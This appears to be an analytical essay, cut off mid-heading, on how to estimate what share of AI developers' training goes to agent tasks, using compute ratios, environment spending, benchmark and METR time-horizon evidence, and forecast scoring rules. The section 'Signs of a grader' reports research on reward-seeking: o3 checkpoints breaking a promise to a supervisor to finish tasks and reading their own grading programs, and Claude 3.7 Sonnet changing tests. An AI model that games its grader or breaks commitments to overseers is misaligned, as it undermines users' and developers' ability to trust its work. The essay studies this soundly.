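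The reports can't show whether any closed developer had begun agent training by the end of 2024, so they don't help in judging the forecasts with the earliest deadlines. Kimi K2, the first of the five models they describe, came out in July 2025, three months after o3.

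## Estimating how much of the training is for agents

OpenAI, Google and xAI have each said they used reinforcement learning to train a main model to use tools, but none has published what share of the training this took up. The forecasters predicted that developers would stop training models *mainly* as chatbots, so a grader needs at least a rough estimate of that share.

Outsiders can compare the computing power used for each kind of training, the number of tasks, the money developers spend on environments, or the number of people working on them. Headcount is the least useful measure because a pretraining run needs few people for the enormous number of chips it uses, while office tasks need many specialists to write and check them. Agent training would therefore look bigger by headcount than by compute. The little information available comes from suppliers. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in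 *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, a data company that works for DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now does mostly reinforcement learning work. That describes the orders Scale receives, and a developer can run the largest part of its training without ordering much from Scale.

Counts of environments are easier to find, but the number of tasks in each varies as much among commercial products as in the published reports. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment-building start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, and found anything from one task to hundreds per environment. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data the company released in December 2026. Given that range, Anthropic's total could be a few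 thousand tasks or several hundred thousand.

### The share calculation

Compute is the best of these measures, but people can still disagree about the same training if they divide by different totals. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 10, of which 5 go to agent tasks. Agent training is then about 4.5% of all training compute and half of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

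If most major developers trained like this, it would be true that at least one of them does some agent training, and that most do. The claim that agent tasks take more than half of all training would be badly wrong, because reinforcement learning of all kinds makes up only 9.1% of it. Whether agent tasks are the largest part of post-training depends on the other 5 units and on how much imitation there is. Agent tasks come first if those 5 units are a mixture of mathematics, single-reply coding and conversation, but they tie with mathematics if all 5 are mathematics.

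The general formula is

    agent share of all training = r · a / (1 + r)

where r is reinforcement learning compute divided by pretraining compute, and a is the fraction of the reinforcement learning that goes to agent tasks. For simplicity it counts mid-training as pretraining and ignores imitation.

| Reinforcement learning per 100 units of pretraining | Fraction on agent tasks | Agent share of all training |
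|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 8.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 300 | 70% | 52.5% |

For the agent share to exceed one half, a must be greater than (1 + r)/2r. This is impossible if reinforcement learning uses the same compute as pretraining, because a would have to exceed 100%. If reinforcement learning uses twice the compute of pretraining, a must exceed 75%, and at three times, two-thirds. Agents can therefore take up most of the training only if reinforcement learning has overtaken pretraining by a wide margin. The claim about post-training hardly depends on r and instead depends on a, which is the number developers disclose least.

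### Published ratios

DeepSeek comes closest to the example. It reported in late 2025 that its post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. That budget covers all post-training, including mathematics, so only part of it went to agent tasks.

The highest figure for a general model comes from xAI. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that, according to the company, Grok 4 used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. To work out reinforcement learning's share of Grok 4's training, we would also need to know how much Grok 3 used relative to its pretraining. Suppose pretraining stayed the same size. If Grok 3's reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as its pretraining, the ratio for Grok 4 would be 10%. If Grok 3's ratio was 10%, Grok 4's two stages would be equal. A slide at the launch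 suggested, though not very clearly, that they were equal.

Reinforcement learning's share of training depends on whether it is measured in chip time or arithmetic operations. Developers pay for chips by the hour, but researchers usually compare training runs by the number of operations, and reinforcement learning performs fewer operations per hour. When Epoch AI estimates training costs, it assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning performs half as many operations as an hour of pretraining. If xAI's two stages took equal chip time, reinforcement learning was 50% of the training by chip time and 33% by operations. If half of the reinforcement learning went to agent tasks, the agent share was 25% by chip time or 17% by operations. Chip time is the better unit for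 a forecast about where developers put their effort, because it is closer to the resources they give up.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, breaks down the computing time used for reinforcement learning. For the larger model, generating the attempts took 43.8% of that time, updating the weights 43.5%, and grading 12.7%. Counting only the weight updates, as would be natural in pretraining, would miss more than half of the total. Generation took about as long as the updates even though it needs fewer operations per token. Training takes six operations per weight per token, by the standard approximation used in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), while generation takes only about two. But a model generates its tokens one after another, which leaves much of the chip idle.

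Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. If half of that money went to reinforcement learning, xAI spent more than ninety times what Xiaomi spent on its larger model. There is no reason to expect one ratio to hold for the whole industry.

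For a specialised product, reinforcement learning may already have overtaken pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that post-training now exceeds pretraining at the leading developers, which doesn't follow from one coding model. For a coding agent, though, one would expect a to be close to 100%, so Composer 1.5 might just satisfy the "more than half" condition, but it would still be a side product.

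This evidence doesn't disprove the claim that most major developers devote most of their training to agents, but the claim seems unlikely. However, the ratios for general models date from 2025, and developers have expanded reinforcement learning since.

### Which pretraining, and whose experiments?

The formula assumes that each model has its own pretraining run. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Suppose that a base model took 100 units of training and that each of three successors added 10 units of reinforcement learning to the one before. Reinforcement learning would then be 30 of the third successor's 130 units, or 23%, but it would be 100% of the training done after the base model was finished. A forecast about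 what developers will "mainly" train for could therefore be false for every model but true for a whole year's training, so resolution criteria should specify whether to count all the training behind each model or only the training done in a given period.

The final training run also accounts for only part of what a developer spends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for developing GPT-5 as a whole, because its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Much of that money went to experiments. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Yet Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most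 of it on research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If a developer runs hundreds of experiments on agent training before one modest final run, an estimate based only on the final run will understate how much the company cares about agents.

Anthropic published some details of how it allocates this compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. Neither category can be used to estimate how much of the training is for agents, because a safety project can involve any kind of training. But the estimates suggest that a company can measure how it divides its compute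 and publish the result without revealing its methods.

### What developers pay for environments

The best-known spending figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* repeated the figure, and it has since circulated widely, often without mention that the spending had only been discussed.

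Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a much lower estimate. It puts Anthropic's spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at roughly tens of millions of dollars a year, and expects three to five times as much in 2026. As a venture capital firm, Wing VC has more reason to exaggerate this market than to play it down, so its low estimate deserves some weight. If "tens of millions" means $50 million, even fivefold growth would reach only $250 million, a quarter of the billion. The rest could have gone to other vendors or to Anthropic's own staff, or Anthropic may never have spent it.

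Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though rare ones cost $20,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that developers then spend about $2,400 in compute on each task during training.

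These prices allow a rough conversion from spending on tasks to the cost of training on them. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion buys a million tasks, and training on all of them would take $2.4 billion of compute. Similarly, $50 million buys 50,000 tasks, which would take $120 million of compute. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, on top of the $8.9 billion in the first half. Training would therefore take about 13% of those nine months' compute spending under the billion-dollar plan, and less than 1% under the lower estimate. I would not rely on either percentage, because both depend on a seller's estimate of how intensively its customers use its products.

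Spending is also a poor measure of how much agent training developers do. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generated environments for about $4.10 each and tasks for about $0.18. A developer could generate more than 5,000 such tasks for the price of one $1,000 task. They would probably be worse, but a developer that learned to generate good ones could double its agent training while spending far less on environments. Companies are also building more environments themselves, partly to hide their training priorities from vendors.

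Not every environment is used for agent training in the strict sense, either. Some buyers use environments as tests, and others use them to collect successful trajectories for a model to imitate. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get working. Vendors often can't tell how their customers use the environments.

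The vendors do agree on the direction of change. Surge AI, which sells environments, called 2025 "the year of RL environments" and wrote that training had moved from rating single responses to multi-step tasks with tools. Surge used to sell mainly human-labelled data, so data on its orders would be good evidence of such a shift, but it has not published any.

### The case that the shift is overstated

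Models still learn mostly from next-token prediction, at least if we measure learning by the amount of information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only 0.29 bits on average for a task that the model passes one time in twenty. A long software attempt may use 131,000 tokens to produce that one result, whereas pretraining on the same number of tokens gives the model a correction for every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, accepts that there has been a massive shift towards reinforcement learning, but the inefficiency it describes is a reason to doubt how far the shift can go.

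Some bits are more valuable than others. Many of those 131,000 corrections are about how to spell names, while the fraction of a bit is about whether the program works. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

Pretraining has also picked up again. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Anyone who said in 2025 that developers had finished with pretraining and moved on to agents mistook a pause for a permanent change.

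A sceptic can also argue that much of the reinforcement learning is not training for agents. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics and code were the most plentiful kinds of task. Mathematics usually needs no environment, and a coding task can require either a single reply or a long project. At Microsoft, the longest of the three specialist runs used single-reply problems. This argument may be getting weaker, since one interviewee thought mathematics was shrinking and several expected rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

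Models are also still trained for conversation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning at Anthropic as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistants", so the same stage trains them to be both agents and chatbots.

### What perplexity leaves out

However, a small share of the compute may determine what a model can do and what it is for. The best evidence for this comes from an argument about safety between OpenAI and Anthropic.

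Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling perplexity a metric for shared safety standards. Pachocki released the company's next-token losses to support a proposal that developers agree on limits to perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as most tests do, and can be measured before the riskier reinforcement learning begins.

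Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections. The most relevant objection is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the figures, as 机器之心 reports them. The index combines many tests and is Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI maintains. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

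| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. A limit on perplexity would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

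Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the measure. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a company could raise its model's perplexity at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable.

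He also argues that a limit would push developers towards smaller base models with more intense reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score. Developers might also move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, which would distort the share calculation too, because r would rise without any change in what the model learned.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence that later training matters out of proportion to its cost, but weaker evidence about how much of that training is for agents. Of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, 15.5 came with o1, whose gains OpenAI attributed to learning to reason. Only 6.5 came with o3, the first main model that OpenAI said it had trained to use tools, and even that gain reflects a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning of all kinds, not only training to use tools.

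An estimate from open models also supports this. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. It finds that performance still improved with newer models, about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure applies neatly to closed models. The figure also includes gains from everything outside pretraining, including longer reasoning at the time of use.

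Whether a small share of compute can determine what a model is for depends partly on how we use the words, and the history of chatbots supports the forecasters. Developers of the first chatbots also spent most of their compute on predicting text. If the largest share of compute decided a model's purpose, no model would count as trained "mainly as a chatbot", and the forecast would have had no starting point. The forecasters must have meant the later training that turned a text predictor into a product. On that reading, a grader should use the 50% in the example rather than the 4.5%.

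However, if 5 units out of 110 can make a model an agent, a similarly small share of training on conversation can keep it a chatbot. Replies to people are short, so training on them uses little compute even at a company that cares a great deal about them. In Microsoft's merger, for example, they made up 2% of the tokens.

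## Using test results as evidence about training

Outsiders can test a developer's models even if it doesn't disclose its methods or how it divides its compute. If a new model finishes long software tasks that its predecessor couldn't, the improvement could come from agent training. It could also come from a stronger base model, a better scaffold, or a longer context, which lets the model use more of its earlier work in a long attempt. A test score reflects the combined effect of all these factors.

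### How far a score should move a belief

The likelihood ratio is the usual tool for weighing such evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

    new odds = old odds × P(evidence | agent training) / P(evidence | no agent training)

Suppose a grader starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

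| Evidence | Probability with agent training | Probability without it | Ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does better at long tasks | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| The developer states that it did agent training | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 98% |
| The model does no better at long tasks | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 17% |

Better scores make agent training only a little more likely, because new models tend to beat old ones on most tests however their developers trained them. A company that had done no agent training would rarely announce that it had. The probability of such an announcement is set at 0.02 rather than zero because the company could mislead or the grader could misread what it said.

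On these figures, no progress at all would be stronger evidence than progress is. A model that improves less than people hoped has still made progress, so it belongs in the top row.

Additional tests provide less evidence when their results may share a cause. Five likelihood ratios of 1.8 multiply to 18.9, which would raise the grader's probability from 50% to 95%, but only if the five results are independent. If a stronger base model caused one of the gains, it probably caused the other four as well.

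### The same model in two scaffolds

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* how agents would score by January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. They made two forecasts because scores depend so much on elicitation, the work put into scaffolds, tools and prompts to get the best out of a model. They expected 54–55% with little elicitation and 85–87% with a lot.

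Their own scaffold was deliberately simple. It gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks this way and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. Scaffolds of that kind often use more computing power per task and separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Anthropic sold two versions of the model under that name, so the two results may come from different versions, but most of the 29-point gap probably came from the difference in scaffolds.

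Context length can affect a score in a similar way. When a model ran out of context, the simple scaffold deleted the earliest messages other than the instructions. A model with a longer context could therefore keep more of the earlier messages without being better at the work.

The scores fell between the two forecasts, at least 22 points above the low one and 8 to 10 points below the high one. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread, put the best result at 75% in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% in DeepSeek's comparison from late that year.

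Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies, and then used that rating to predict its score as an agent. Almost all the models in their data came from a period when developers improved models mainly through pretraining. Their high forecast is therefore a rough estimate of where scores were heading before agent training reached the main models, and the score of 77.2% doesn't exceed it. OpenAI, Google and xAI say they introduced agent training in their main models during 2025, but that year's SWE-Bench scores can be explained without it.

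Developers may have reached those scores with simpler scaffolds than the high forecast assumed. If so, training had enabled the models to do some of the work that the surrounding code used to do. Testing this would require running the old and new models in the same scaffold, and even that would not separate the effects of agent training from those of a better base model.

### One model in one simulated company

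A cleaner experiment is to train a single model and test it before and after. Surge AI, which sells environments, did this in Corecraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts where the model works in customer support.

Surge first used Corecraft as a test. In November and December 2025, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave a dozen models 150 tasks there, from counting a month's refunds to finding the cheapest fix for a set of incompatible parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Developers have since replaced the models several times, so the scores are out of date, but the mistakes are still instructive.

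In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the name with the space, got no results, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as odd and searched by product name instead. Agent training would ideally teach a model to recover from unexpected replies in this way. A grader who relied on this task would therefore have been more confident about agent training at Anthropic than at Google, but the two companies' statements support the reverse.

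The training experiment followed in February 2026. In *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, an open model from Zhipu AI with 357 billion weights, for one epoch, a single pass through the training tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, and group-relative scoring compared the attempts. Another language model judged which expert-written criteria each final response met, and the reward was the share it met. In the tests on Corecraft, a response passed only if it met every criterion.

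| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft tasks not used in training | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Toolathlon, average of three runs | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, several commands at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, one command | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

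Toolathlon provides the strongest evidence of the outside tests because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading students' assignments, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The model also became more reliable, solving 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

Since the base model was the same before and after, the training very probably caused these gains, but it is less clear that they required agent training. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second copy on something else with the same computing power, and Microsoft had found that training on science problems answered in a single reply also improved its agent. They tried only one model, which had probably already had some agent training, since Zhipu gave it to the previous version, GLM-4.5. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that its environments work.

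The experiment supports a high value for the first probability in the likelihood ratio, the chance of a gain if a developer does agent training. It doesn't show how often gains occur without such training, and the ratio is so close to 1 because that second probability is also high.

The results also show that training on a narrow range of tasks can easily distort a ranking. The trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 33.5%, on the Corecraft tasks, but on Toolathlon it placed between Grok 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A surprisingly high score on a single test may mean only that the developer trained the model on similar tasks.

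Changing the tasks can affect a score more than changing the model. GPT-5.2 completed about 60% of the original 150 tasks in December 2025, but only 29.2% of an expanded set in the later study. That study counted a task as passed only if the response met every criterion. Putting the two figures on one chart would make the model appear to have got much worse.

### The jump that didn't come

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance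 is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the agent itself usually works several times faster than a person.

METR also chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. That is a fair way to find out what a model can do, but the scaffold can differ between models in the series.

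At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. Developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, and he thought this might produce a horizon of eight hours by late summer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

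In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt wrote that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He concluded that progress was roughly 50% faster than its historical rate, but that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump. Even that speedup might have come from a single jump when o3 was released, with progress close to the old rate afterwards.

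If o3's tool training helped, we would expect a step up in test results at o3. But o3 also had far more reinforcement learning of every kind, so the step up doesn't show that tool training caused it.

The missing jump is weak evidence against agent training. Suppose such a jump had a 30% chance of appearing if developers were doing agent training and a 10% chance if they weren't. Seeing it would have raised a 50% belief in agent training to 75%, but not seeing it lowers that belief only to 44%, because a jump was unlikely either way.

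In this case, the developers had also said that they were training models to be agents. The forecast about training came true between April and July 2025, but the hoped-for jump in ability did not appear in those months.

The evidence was relevant to how soon AI might automate AI research, and Greenblatt used it to cut his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. One reader objected that this might read too much into a single release, since OpenAI could have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That possibility is another reason not to infer a developer's training methods from its latest score.

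### From two hours to a working week

Greenblatt expected the horizon to go on doubling about every 170 days. Since then it has grown much faster.

| METR's measurement | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
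| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March she thought this prediction was much too low. METR published its latest update on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week.

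If a working week is 40 hours, the record has reached Cotra's 80th percentile. Greenblatt's 170-day doubling, starting from GPT-5, would have given only about 11 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. These comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks, but the gap is too large for the changes to matter much.

Agent training is a possible but unproven explanation for the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, makes a related case. It estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributed the difference to reinforcement learning. A developer can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over within a year or two while that spending is a small part of its budget. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, so the essay predicted that slower growth would return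 in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, and growth had not slowed by November 2026.

But by then reinforcement learning was only one possible explanation, because pretraining was improving quickly again and AI systems were doing more of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Faster research can improve any part of training, so it would lengthen the horizon even if agent tasks had not grown as a share of training.

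METR's investigators saw Anthropic's internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute spent on training in each domain, which are close to the figures a grader would want. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

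The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged that by January 2026 its test had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that the test couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks.

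The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

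Equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally hard, though. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model can move through the easier range with little real improvement, and an observer might then credit the gain to a new kind of training. This can't explain the growth in the table, because o3's time horizon was already above 30 minutes.

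The pattern of models' strengths and weaknesses may be more informative about training than the pace of improvement. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning would produce this unevenness because it works best where a program can check the result, whereas a better base model should improve performance more evenly. The pattern therefore suggests reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether the training tasks had several steps, because training only on single-reply mathematics and coding problems would also produce a model that is strong where answers can be checked.

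### Signs of a grader

Training may also leave habits that show up in a model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour the grader scores highly, so a model may come to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

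The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore set the grader's preferences against users' preferences. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what graders and users prefer, never how AI models respond, so a model can't produce the effect by imitating behaviour described in them. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking to that extent.

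The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

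In a test of honesty, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

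The later versions might have absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found none that could account for the change. But their results cover only a narrow range of tests and a run without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI sold.

Reward-seeking is weak evidence of *agent* training, because single-reply reasoning training also uses a grader. The study didn't compare models trained on the two kinds of task. The increase was clearest in the promise test and in short Python problems that take a single reply. In ordinary programming exercises where the model worked as an agent, the increase was smaller and the results were mixed. If agent training in particular had caused the reward-seeking, one would expect a clear increase in those exercises.

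In the same study, some versions of o3 searched their workspace for the program that would grade them and read it, in up to a third of attempts on some tests. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes to tests, a model is less likely to learn this habit from training on single replies. It could still have learned about grading scripts from code in its pretraining data.

Outsiders can look for that behaviour in any model they can connect to a workspace. They can't repeat the main experiment on a closed model, because they would need versions saved partway through training and permission to train them further. A company willing to grant that access could more easily publish which tasks it trained the model on.

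## Scoring forecasts that had short deadlines

After establishing whether and when an event happened, a grader must still choose how to score the forecast. Common scoring methods can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. The choice matters most for short deadlines, because a good forecast can be scored as a failure if a model reaches customers a few months late.

### One probability and one outcome

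The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

    Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A forecaster who gave a 70% chance to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better to say 50% every time.

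The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

    Log score = − log(probability of the actual outcome)

The log loss is 0.36 for the 70% forecast and 1.61 for the 20% one, and lower is again better. A language model's loss on a single token is calculated with the same formula.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 after saying 70%, but 0.30 after saying 100%. The log score penalizes extreme answers that turn out wrong more heavily. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of 0% would get an infinite log score. The log score is therefore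 better for rare disasters, where it matters whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%. The Brier score suits a short list of ordinary questions, because one very wrong answer can't dominate the overall score.

A nearly perfect score can mean very little. On 3 May 2023, during the excitement over AutoGPT, NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus users about language models running in agent scaffolds: *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* The 226 forecasters as a group gave it a 1% chance, and the question resolved No, so their Brier score is 0.01², or 0.0001.

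Hardly anyone disagreed, so the question couldn't separate good forecasters from bad ones. A forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025, only 0.0024 worse than the 1% forecast. For an event that happened, the scores for 60% and 50% differ by 0.09, nearly forty times as much. The date of the forecast matters too, because the 1% is the figure Metaculus shows for the closed question, and people could revise their answers until 30 June, when the event had a day left to happen. Metaculus also lists a "spot scoring time" of 4 May, the day after the question opened, and a forecast from that day would be a harder test.

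### Late or never

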